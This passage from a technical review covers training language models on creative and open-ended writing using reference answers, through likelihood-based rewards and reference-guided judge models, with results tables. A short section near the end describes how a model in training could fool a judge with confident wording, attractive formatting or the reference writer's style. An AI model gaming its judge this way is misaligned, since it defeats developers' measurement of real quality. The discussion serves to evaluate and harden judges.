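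There is little direct evidence on rubrics and creative writing. *RISE-RL* (2026) reports that ordinary rubric training made Qwen3-4B's creative writing less coherent and weaker in style. Using the rubric to guide the model selectively during training improved every measure of quality and raised variety by 5.8%. So rubrics can be useful for creative work, but perhaps more as guidance than as a score.

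The adversarial critic can't check a poem against a source like Wikipedia. It might flag the last line as flat, but the validator would need literary judgment to check this. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to stories, though they tested it only on biographies and code. Treating a single failure as decisive also suits programs better than poems, since a poem can be good despite a weak line.

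Choosing between two poems requires no keywords or criteria, so VMR-RLVR loses the least here. But it depends on the preference labels being right, and they record only which poem someone preferred. It may also make the model's approach more uniform. Zhang, Ding and colleagues mapped the model's reasoning on 60 creative-writing prompts by meaning and found that it formed fewer, denser clusters after training. They see this as a sign of general strategies that work across prompts, but it could also mean that the model plans different stories in much the same way.

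## Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference more probable

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For a poem about leaving home, the model might use this step to choose an image and plan the ending. A developer can use the reference answer to train this step. The model writes its reasoning, a program adds the reference after it, and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to the reference. Nobody has to grade the model's own answer, and in some versions the model never writes one.

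If the question is "What is 17 times 24?", reasoning that reaches 340 plus 68 makes the reference answer "408" almost certain, while reasoning with a mistake makes it unlikely. Computing this probability requires one pass through the reference and no text generation. This step took about 5% of training time in *NOVER* (2025), which applies the idea to stories and other tasks.

It's uncertain how much open-ended answers can improve with better reasoning. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written by each of three stronger models. Its score on creative prompts from Arena-Hard rose from 25.7 to 31.8 with the best of these, but only to 26.3 and 27.6 with the other two. *R2-Write* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning, and reports that reasoning improved writing much less than mathematics.

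### Turning the probability into a reward

Let $x$ be the prompt, $c$ the reasoning and $z$ a reference of $T$ tokens. Let $p_t$ be the probability the model assigns to token $t$ of the reference, given the prompt, the reasoning and the earlier reference tokens.

VeriFree, a method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, rewards the probability of the whole reference:

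$$r_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi_\theta(z \mid x, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward under RLVR. For example, if the reasoning leaves an 80% chance that the model will write the correct answer, "408", RLVR samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise, whereas VeriFree always gives 0.8. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never makes the training updates noisier.

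A single token can change the product a lot. *RLPR* (2025) gives the example of token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold. *RLPR* therefore uses the mean, which only rises from 0.54 to 0.55:

$$r_{\text{RLPR}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Another option is the log-probability, which is what SFT maximises, except that the reasoning now comes before the reference:

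$$r_{\text{log}} = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

JEPO takes the average probability over a group of $G$ rollouts before taking the logarithm:

$$r_{\text{JEPO}} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi_\theta(z \mid x, c_i)\Big)$$

A rollout's advantage is the difference between this value and the same value computed without that rollout. Suppose two rollouts give the reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005. Averaging their log-probabilities gives the same result as if both had a probability of 0.05, because the logarithm drops steeply as a probability nears zero. JEPO averages the probabilities themselves, which gives about 0.25, so a bad rollout lowers the group's value much less.

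### The two parts of the update

In all these methods, the reward depends on the model in training, so the gradient has two parts. For a reward $r(c)$ that scores one rollout at a time, it is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\, r(c)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla r(c) \,\big]$$

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reasoning. The second part changes how the model predicts the reference after that reasoning. With the log-probability reward, this part is ordinary SFT on the reference, with the reasoning as extra context.

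VeriFree multiplies the SFT part by the probability of the reference, which Zhou and colleagues see as an advantage. Suppose the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples, but the reference is "6". The log-probability method still trains the model to write "6" after that reasoning, which teaches it to ignore its conclusion. VeriFree gives this example little weight because "6" is improbable after that reasoning.

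### Why the probability of a long reference vanishes

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared all four rewards. On mathematics problems, their best Qwen model gave the reference a mean log-probability of about −0.39 per token. At that level, a three-token answer has a probability of

$$e^{-0.39 \times 3} \approx 0.31$$

On general instructions the best mean was about −0.89, and a 200-token reference has a probability of

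$$e^{-0.89 \times 200} \approx 10^{-77}$$

If a better plan raises the mean to −0.85, the reference becomes about 3,000 times as probable, but the VeriFree reward changes by only about $10^{-74}$. Both parts of the update are then far too small for the model to learn anything. The log-probability reward rises from −178 to −170, a change easily large enough to learn from.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, could bring tiny rewards to a normal scale, but the best rollout would then get nearly all the credit. In a group of four, the best would have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each, however good the second-best was. Ranking rollouts by the log-probability of the reference avoids this, and both *NOVER* and *OPERA* use ranks.

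### Results on short answers

Zhou and colleagues trained VeriFree on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 59.8% to 67.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A version that used a separate model to check answers reached 65.9%.

Even a short answer can have several correct forms, such as "8/5" and "1.6". When Zhou and colleagues added other correct forms to the references for a set of mathematics problems, accuracy improved only slightly. Using a single reference therefore reduces accuracy very little when correct answers differ only in notation.

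In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) compared the log-probability reward with a right-or-wrong reward. Training with either reward gave a score of 31.5% on mathematics and science tests. On general tests, the log-probability reward gave 36.4%, compared with 34.6% for the right-or-wrong reward.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 3 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems, MATH and DeepScaleR. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks its most probable next token. SFT here means training the model to give the answer without reasoning.

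| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| SFT | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |

The paper reports that every probability-based reward beat the right-or-wrong reward, but log-probability scored slightly below it on Qwen with DeepScaleR. Most gaps are small, though, and each figure averages only two runs. JEPO, which the researchers tested with smaller groups, did about as well as log-probability.

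The rewards differ more when the model samples its answers at random. On MATH, Qwen got 44.2% right when trained with the log-probability reward and 53.3% with the probability reward. The log-probability reward falls sharply when the model is confidently wrong, so the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, including wrong ones. As a result, its perplexity on the references is much better, at 1.55 compared with 5.85 for the probability reward. Spreading probability this way may suit open-ended tasks better, because the other plausible answers are often good.

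### Results on long answers

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows perplexity on held-out references, where lower is better, with the average reasoning length in tokens in brackets.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, instructions | Qwen, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
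| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| SFT | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |

The log-probability reward matches SFT to two decimal places in every column because the two methods are practically the same by the end of training. By then, the reasoning has shrunk to between 5 and 17 tokens, about five of which are formatting.

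Rewarding only the probability of the reference did not improve the models' proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. On Alpaca instructions, it made Llama worse and Qwen somewhat better. The reward may have had an effect there because some of the answers are short.

These figures measure only how well each model predicts references. Nobody judged the models' own proofs or replies. In the RLVRR experiments, which did score models' own answers, a reward based on the reference's probability was also only slightly better than SFT.

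### Why the reasoning disappeared

Before any training, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning from Llama for each of 100 problems. Within a problem, the reference tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning. It was also more probable straight after the question than after reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore pushed the model towards shorter reasoning. Reasoning shortened on MATH too, but it lengthened again as training continued.

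They tried three remedies:

- **A stronger KL penalty** kept the reasoning closer to its original length, but the references became less probable.
- **A penalty for short reasoning**, with minimum lengths from 100 to 500 tokens, had the same drawback.
- **A warm start** first used SFT to teach the model to write the reference after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched SFT.

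The researchers suggest two explanations. Long reasoning may take longer to learn, because training has to identify which of hundreds of tokens earned the reward. In another study with about ten times as much training, JEPO overtook SFT, which fits this explanation. But slow learning doesn't explain why the reasoning shortened on MATH with log-probability and not with plain probability. The researchers also suggest that a model can plan internally while it writes a long answer, whereas an answer like "408" is too short for that.

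Another possibility is that planning makes the reference harder to predict when a prompt has many good answers. In the earlier example, where reference poems split 40/30/30 between the journey, the bedroom and the farewell, a model that copies those shares has an average log-likelihood of −1.09. Suppose its reasoning instead commits to the journey, which raises the journey's probability to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the others. The average is now

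$$0.4 \log 0.9 + 0.6 \log 0.05 \approx -1.84$$

A writer has to choose an approach, but the log-probability reward penalises the model for choosing one. The model earns more by leaving several approaches open or by not planning at all. Rewarding plain probability instead would teach the model to commit to the most popular approach every time, as would any reward for matching the reference.

JEPO largely avoids this penalty if the group is large. If the rollouts commit to the three approaches in proportion to their shares, the average probability of each approach stays close to its share, and the reward is again about −1.09. A group of four, the size used in these experiments, will often miss one approach, so some of the penalty remains.

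Kwiatkowski and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it's right, rewarding the reference's probability should work better when the prompt already specifies the reference's approach.

### Planning the next chapter of a novel

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses prompts of this kind to train a model to plan the next chapter of a book, drawing on 30 recently published books. The prompt includes a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a synopsis of the next one. The synopsis is about 7% as long as the chapter.

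A frozen copy of the starting model then tries to predict the real chapter $z$, once with the plan $c$ and once without it. The method, VR-CLI, bases the reward on how much the plan lowers perplexity, in percent:

$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(z \mid x, c)}{\text{PPL}(z \mid x)}\right)$$

The reward for a plan is 0 if it improves perplexity by less than 0.05%, 0.5 for an improvement of up to 1%, 0.9 for up to 2%, and 1 beyond that. Because perplexity is a per-token measure, even a 1% fall makes a 2,000-token chapter about 500 million times as probable.

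Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict. After training, the average improvement ranged from 0.6% for historical fiction to 1.7% for science fiction.

The copy that predicts the chapter never changes, so the update has no SFT part. The model therefore can't earn a reward the way it did with the log-probability reward, by dropping its plan and learning the chapters directly. The frozen copy also writes the new chapters, so any difference between chapters written with trained and untrained plans comes from the plans.

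People who work in creative writing compared chapters from the different versions.

| Trained plans compared with | Estimated chance that a reader prefers trained plans |
|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5% |
| Untrained plans | 64.7% |
| SFT on the chapters | 90.0% |

Each row is based on only 20 judgements, so the lead over untrained plans could easily be due to chance. SFT was also a weak baseline, since it had only 1,004 chapters to train on and its output was so repetitive that readers strongly preferred the original model's. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to anything the models wrote.

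Gurung and Lapata also checked whether the reward matches readers' preferences. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with those preferences, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

A plan can also raise the chapter's probability while containing little information about it. A follow-up, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), gives the example of vague statements such as "the chapter is interesting". It adds a penalty when a plan makes a random chapter from another book more probable, so a plan that would suit any novel gets little reward.

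### Ranking the reasoning behind short stories

*NOVER* uses a similar reward on a wider range of tasks, including short stories that explain social situations to autistic children. It ranks the rollouts in each group by the perplexity of the reference after their reasoning, with the lowest first. In a group of eight, the first rollout earns 1, the next 7/8, and so on. A rollout earns an extra reward for each other rollout in the group whose reasoning is both longer and less helpful. A copy of the model, updated every 100 steps, computes the perplexity.

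The table shows scores on the stories, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.7% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 20.1% | 37.9% |
| NOVER | 41.6% | 50.8% |
| Developer's own post-trained version | 21.3% | 67.7% |

NOVER does much better than SFT on the same references. On the larger model, it still does much worse than Qwen's general post-trained version, which had no special training on these stories. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would improve a model that already writes well.

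Early versions of NOVER also had trouble with reasoning length. The model sometimes stopped reasoning and wrote only a keyword, and sometimes produced endless garbled text. Updating the copy and rewarding efficient reasoning fixed both problems, and training then stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps.

The formula for perplexity may also have helped keep the reasoning from disappearing. NOVER divides the reference's average negative log-probability per token by $1 + \log n$, where $n$ is the length of the reasoning, before converting it to perplexity. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.89 regardless of the reasoning. Ten tokens of reasoning give a perplexity of 1.31, while 200 tokens give 1.15. The longer reasoning ranks higher even though it hasn't made the reference more probable.

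The best result on the stories came from a version that used no reference stories. The 7B model wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and the reward was the probability of a set of written criteria for good stories, given the story. This raised the score from 50.8% to 64.4%, and human readers of 100 examples preferred the new stories on every criterion. A description of what makes a story good seems to have been more useful here than an example.

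### Searching for reasoning that fits the reference

In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) used the reference's probability to create training data instead of using it as a reward. They collected good answers to open-ended prompts, including Reddit stories and passages from classic books, as references. For each reference, a 32-billion-parameter model drafted the reasoning that might have led to it. The model then rewrote the draft one segment at a time, with the reference in view, and kept the version of each segment that made the reference most probable.

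This produced 20,000 examples, each with a prompt, reasoning and a reference. Wang and colleagues used SFT to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on these and about 17,000 other examples, which mostly covered mathematics, code and science. They call the result DeepWriter-8B. The table shows its scores on WritingBench, averaged over six subject areas, and on open-ended text from HelloBench, another writing benchmark. Language models judged the responses on both benchmarks.

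| Training data | WritingBench | HelloBench |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 71.8 | 87.5 |
| First drafts of the reasoning | 68.0 | 84.5 |
| No open-ended examples | 62.7 | 73.7 |

The search improves on the first drafts by 3 to 4 points, so reasoning that makes the reference more probable seems to be better training data. It's harder to tell how much the reasoning itself adds, because the last row removes both the reasoning and the reference answers, and the experiments don't include SFT on the same references without reasoning.

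The model learns the reasoning by SFT, so the reasoning can't gradually disappear during training. The search also avoids committing to the wrong approach, because the model that writes the plan has already seen which approach the reference takes. DeepWriter then learns to plan just as decisively for new prompts, where it has no reference to match.

### Adding reinforcement learning after SFT

*OPERA* combines SFT on reasoning with a reward based on the reference. In the first stage, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes 20,000 examples for a smaller model to copy. Whenever the larger model writes a phrase that signals reconsideration, such as "wait" or "let me think", it generates several continuations and keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

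The second stage uses GRPO with two rewards. One ranks the rollouts by the log-probability of the reference, placed after the model's reasoning $c$ and its own answer $y$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, c_i, y_i) > \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, c_j, y_j)\big]$$

One reward is the share of the other rollouts that a rollout ranks above. Because the context includes the rollout's answer, a poem that resembles the reference can rank higher, so this reward is somewhat like an overlap score. The other reward counts the steps where the model reconsiders and the reference becomes more probable as a result.

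| Training of Qwen3-8B | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench | HelloBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 75.1 | 37.1 |
| SFT stage | 71.9 | 76.6 | 42.0 |
| SFT, then ranking reward only | 71.3 | 77.2 | 41.6 |
| SFT, then reconsidering reward only | 68.6 | 77.0 | 46.6 |
| SFT, then both | 72.9 | 78.2 | 49.8 |
| SFT, then a rubric reward | 71.5 | 76.4 | 45.1 |

Most of the gain in creative writing comes from copying the larger model. This is even clearer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose creative-writing score rose from 37.8 to 63.2 with SFT and then to 67.1 with reinforcement learning. The largest gain from reinforcement learning is on HelloBench, but Jiang, Fan and colleagues stretched that benchmark's scale by a factor of four, so Qwen's 7.8-point gain is about 2 points on the original scale.

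The ranking reward alone left all three scores close to their SFT-stage values. This agrees with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results, even though ranking avoids the vanishing probabilities. The two rewards together did better than either alone, and better than a rubric, but the differences were small and language models did all the judging.

### Why the results may differ

Perplexity may understate how much a plan helps. When a model predicts the reference poem, the first two lines already mention the door and the train, so a plan does little to help it predict the rest. A plan could matter much more when the model writes its own poem, because it has no reference lines to follow. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only prediction, while the more positive studies had people or judge models read what the models wrote.

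The comparison with SFT may also depend on how many references are available for training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 per dataset, while Gurung and Lapata used only about 1,000 chapters and *NOVER* used about 4,000 stories. With so few references, a model trained to copy them may overfit, and rewarding its reasoning could be a safer way to use them.

It is easier to test how much the guidance in the prompt matters. Gurung and Lapata's model is given a synopsis of the next chapter before it starts to plan. Repeating the training without the synopsis would show whether the reward still produces useful plans when the story could go in many directions.

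## Giving the reference to a judge model

A reference-guided judge is a language model that reads the prompt, the reference answer and one or two new answers, then gives a score or picks the better answer. The developer doesn't have to extract keywords or write a rubric first, and the judge needs no special training.

Unlike an overlap score, such a judge can accept an answer that looks nothing like the reference. BLEU would give a good poem about an empty bedroom almost no credit against the reference poem about leaving home. A judge could accept the bedroom poem because it uses a few plain objects and leaves the sadness unstated, as the reference does, and does so equally well.

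How tolerant the judge is also affects variety. Suppose reference poems split 40/30/30 between the journey, the bedroom and the farewell, as before, and a judge gives a good poem 1 if it takes the same approach as the reference and $v$ if it takes another. An approach with share $p_k$ then earns, on average,

$$p_k + (1 - p_k)\,v = v + (1 - v)\,p_k$$

With $v = 0$, this is the matching reward from before, which raised the share of journey poems from 40% to 64% at a KL penalty strength of 0.1. With $v = 0.8$, the share rises only to 45%, and with $v = 1$ it stays at 40%. A small bias can still have a large effect if the penalty is weak. At a strength of 0.02, the judge with $v = 0.8$ also raises the share to 64%.

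### Two sets of instructions

Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts for judges that compare a pair of answers. With RefEval, the judge picks the answer that follows the instruction better. The prompt presents the reference as an example of a successful answer and tells the judge to check facts against it and consider how closely each answer matches it. With RefMatch, the judge picks the answer that is more similar to the reference. This prompt tells the judge to work out first which aspects of the reference are essential, and to give no credit for shared words if an answer doesn't follow the instruction.

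RefEval and RefMatch both ask about closeness to the reference and discourage content that goes beyond it. But with RefEval, a judge can choose a good bedroom poem over a clumsy train poem, while RefMatch gives it a reason to choose the train poem.

### How often the judges agree with people

The researchers tested 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as judges on 1,385 comparisons that people had labelled. The comparisons come from five datasets, including two from LLMBar, a benchmark of how well judges recognise answers that follow instructions. GPT-4o wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that matched the human choice.

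| Prompt | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF's | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues' | 73.7% | 77.7% (RefMatch), 79.1% (RefEval) |

Adding a reference to the two older prompts raised scores by only about 2 points, compared with 5.4 for RefEval. Improving the reference alone made even less difference. With LLMBar's prompt, judges that wrote their own references scored 73.3%, 0.7 points less than with GPT-4o's.

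Shi and colleagues conclude that judges need explicit instructions on how to use a reference. A variant of RefEval with LLMBar-style rules scored only 75.2%, so the exact wording matters too. RefEval's advantage also varies by dataset. On MT-Bench, it scored 76.7%, practically the same as the 76.5% for HREF's prompt without a reference.

Weak judges gained the most.

| Judge | LLMBar's prompt, no reference | Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | RefEval |
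|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, 12 of the 17 points gained came from a better prompt and only 5 from the reference and the instructions for using it. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, RefEval scored 87.6% and RefMatch 84.6%, compared with 86.8% without a reference. Such references probably give a strong judge little new information. These are all older models, so current judges may gain even less from model-written references.

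GRPO needs a score for each rollout, so judges also need to score single answers accurately. Shi and colleagues had judges rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner. Giving the judges a reference raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for the open models and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But a five-point scale produces many ties, which give GRPO less to learn from.

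References also made the judges agree with each other more often, in 81.4% of cases compared with 76.6% without them. This is useful if the reference leads them all to the right answer. On an open-ended prompt, they could also agree because they all adopt the preferences expressed in the reference.

### How good the reference has to be

To test whether better references help strong judges, an NLP expert on the team edited 23 of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar's adversarial dataset without seeing the answers being compared. The edits raised GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval from 86.8% to 88.4%, and three other judges gained about 2 points each.

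The evidence that editing the references helps GPT-4o is weak. Its gain of 1.6 points is about five of the dataset's 319 comparisons. The team also edited references only for comparisons that GPT-4o got wrong, so its verdicts on those could only improve. The paper also reports 88.9% for GPT-4o on this dataset with unedited references, which would leave no gain. The other judges' results are more convincing because the team didn't use those judges' mistakes to choose which references to edit.

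References from weaker models still helped a little. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, average accuracy on four datasets was 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 85.0% with references from a 12-billion-parameter model, and 83.4% with references from an older 7-billion-parameter model. Without a reference, average accuracy was 83.2% in the paper's table but 80.3% in its text.

A judge can also compare the same two answers several times, with a different reference each time, and take a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with the best single reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Putting three references into one prompt worked less well. On four datasets, RefMatch scored 77.0% with a single reference, while judges given three scored 76.2% when asked which answer was more similar to the whole set and 74.8% when asked which had the best match with any one reference. The last result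 is disappointing because that instruction should suit open-ended tasks, where a good answer needs to resemble only one of the references.

References matter most when the judge couldn't have answered the question itself. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with detailed reference answers and then mark models' answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references on questions it had answered wrongly, its agreement with the experts was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-7B with a human reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

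The researchers also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference shown to the judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's correct answer | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

Giving the judge an unrelated reference worked about as well as giving it none, so the benefit comes from the reference's content, not from simply having an example in the prompt. A wrong reference made the judge's grading clearly worse. Model-written references carry this risk in practice. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 references that MT-Bench supplies for those 40 questions, they found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of them.

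Judge models don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in references that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by them. This protects against a bad reference, but it also means a judge may reject a correct one because it learned something false.

### What happens on creative prompts

RefEval's 79.1% is weak evidence about creative writing. About 30% of the comparisons are summaries, and LLMBar favours pairs with an objective difference in quality. MT-Bench devotes two of its eight categories to writing and role-play, and the HREF data include 70 comparisons on prompts that ask for new text. Together, these make up about 9% of the total if MT-Bench's comparisons are spread evenly across its categories. Shi and colleagues also left out HREF's brainstorming and open questions, partly because they are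 more subjective.

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report results for each type of task, including those two. They collected 438 prompts with human-written references and 1,752 pairs of model answers. Four people judged each pair without seeing the reference, and the table shows how often two judge models agreed with them.

| Task | Llama-3.1-70B, no reference | Llama-3.1-70B, human reference | GPT-4 Turbo, no reference | GPT-4 Turbo, human reference |
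|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 64.8% | 73.0% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 70.5% |
| Generation | 64.1% | 70.3% | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Summarisation | 68.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| All 11 types | 66.2% | 67.9% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

References helped both judges with questions about a given text, where the right answer is in the prompt, but not with brainstorming. On generation prompts, such as a request for a poem about tacos, Llama-3.1-70B gained 6.2 points, while GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small Llama model each lost between 1 and 3. Each prompt type has only about 160 comparisons on average, so differences of a few points could be noise. People also disagreed a lot on generation prompts, where one person's choice matched the most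 common choice among the other three only 66.3% of the time.

Human references worked better for these judges than references from GPT-4 Turbo. But when Lyu and colleagues had the same judges compare models' answers directly with the human references, the judges strongly preferred the models' answers. A reference can therefore improve a judge's decisions even if the judge rates it as worse writing. It would be a mistake to reward a model simply because such a judge prefers its answer to the reference.

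The clearest evidence that references can make a judge model's scores worse comes from tests on stories. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores.

| Task | No reference | Human reference | Rewritten answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Summaries | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Stories | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

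Giving judge models a human reference improved their scoring of translations but made their scoring of stories about a quarter worse. For a Llama-3.1-8B judge trained for evaluation, the correlation on stories fell from 0.257 to 0.088. The references resembled the answers most in translation and least in stories, which fits the idea that references help less as tasks become more open-ended.

The last column shows the researchers' solution, in which a model first improves the answer and the judge then uses the improved version as the reference. This reference takes the same approach as the answer, so the judge can focus on how well the answer carries it out. In one example, a story begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human ending the child chokes, while in a model's rather garbled ending he drops some apples. Human raters gave the model's ending 3.8. GPT-4 gave it 1 when the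 reference was the human ending, and 3 when the reference was an improved version of the model's ending.

On stories, though, the rewritten reference is only slightly better than no reference, at 0.251 against 0.238. It also brings in no outside evidence, because the rewriting model can fix only the faults it recognises. A dull idea may remain in the rewrite, and the original may then look fine by comparison. In training, every rollout would need its own rewrite, which adds a lot of text generation.

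General instructions show a similar pattern. When GPT-4 used its own direct answer as the reference, its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.9% on LLMBar but fell from 70.9% to 67.7% on AlpacaFarm, a more open-ended set of instructions. With rewriting, its accuracy was 79.0% on LLMBar and 72.9% on AlpacaFarm.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also concludes that references help when only one answer is acceptable and hurt when many are. Its evidence of harm is less certain. A judge checking 310 summaries wrongly flagged more correct sentences when it had a reference, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

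### Whether RefEval's rules suit a poem

RefEval instructs the judge to prefer brief answers and to discourage anything "extraneous" that isn't in the reference. These rules suit LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer has an engaging tone or attractive formatting but doesn't do what the user asked. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 67.8% without a reference to 74.9% with RefEval.

The same rules could do harm when the judge grades the poem about leaving home. The reference has four lines, so a judge that applies the rules literally would mark down a good twelve-line poem. It could also treat a brother, a dog or a joke as extraneous because the reference has none. This would lower $v$, the score in the earlier formula for a good poem that takes another approach.

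Other prompts are more permissive. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, instructs its judges to credit departures from the reference solution if the argument is legally sound. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) includes a prompt that supplies the reference as extra context but still has the judge evaluate the whole response. A creative-writing version could instruct the judge to use the reference only as a standard of quality and to ignore differences in subject, form and length unless the user specified them.

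LitBench's story pairs would be a good test of such a prompt. Reddit users often post several stories in reply to one writing prompt, so a third story could be the reference. If a judge matched readers' votes more often with the permissive prompt than with RefEval, the rule about extra content would probably be the reason.

### What developers report

Developers have used reference-guided judges for some tasks in general post-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward in Alibaba's final stage of reinforcement learning. Programs check whether answers follow instructions and formats that have precise rules. For some other tasks, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the answer against a reference, which avoids rejecting good answers because of their format. For a broader range of requests, a reward model trained on human preferences scores answers without a reference,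 which is meant to make the model more engaging and helpful.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that checks whether a response matches the reference when a question has a known free-form answer. For creative writing, the reward model scores the response without a reference, using only the question and the response. This is sensible given the results on stories, but both reports describe models that are now old, and practice may have changed.

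### Whether a model can still fool the judge

Judges are harder to fool when they have a reference, but it still happens often. LLMBar's adversarial answers are written to look better than they are, and the 11 open judges chose them 32.2% of the time without a reference and 25.1% of the time with RefEval.

A model in training can't copy the reference, because only the judge sees it. To exploit the judge, the model has to find habits that work across many prompts, such as confident wording or attractive formatting. If one model wrote all the references, imitating its style would be another such habit, and RefMatch would reward it directly. This habit would be harder to learn if different people wrote the references.

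References also make some judges more consistent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a verdict changed when they swapped the order of the two answers. On MT-Bench, adding a reference cut this rate from 49.1% to 22.8% for the Llama judge and from 10.3% to 6.5% for GPT-4. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4's rate rose slightly, from 20.0% to 22.2%.

None of this measures what happens over thousands of training steps. To measure that, a developer could train a model against a reference-guided judge and regularly have people or stronger judges check whether its answers are still improving, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with rubrics.

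*GPBam* tests its judges with three answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts of the case. For a poem, the equivalents would be the reference poem, a good poem on another subject, and the prompt reworded as four lines of verse. A judge that scores the last two highly isn't reliable enough to supply rewards. For creative work, the judge would also need to be tested on a good poem on the right subject that takes a different approach from the reference, since it could pass the other three tests just by rewarding resemblance to the reference.

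## Training a judge to tell references from the model's own answers

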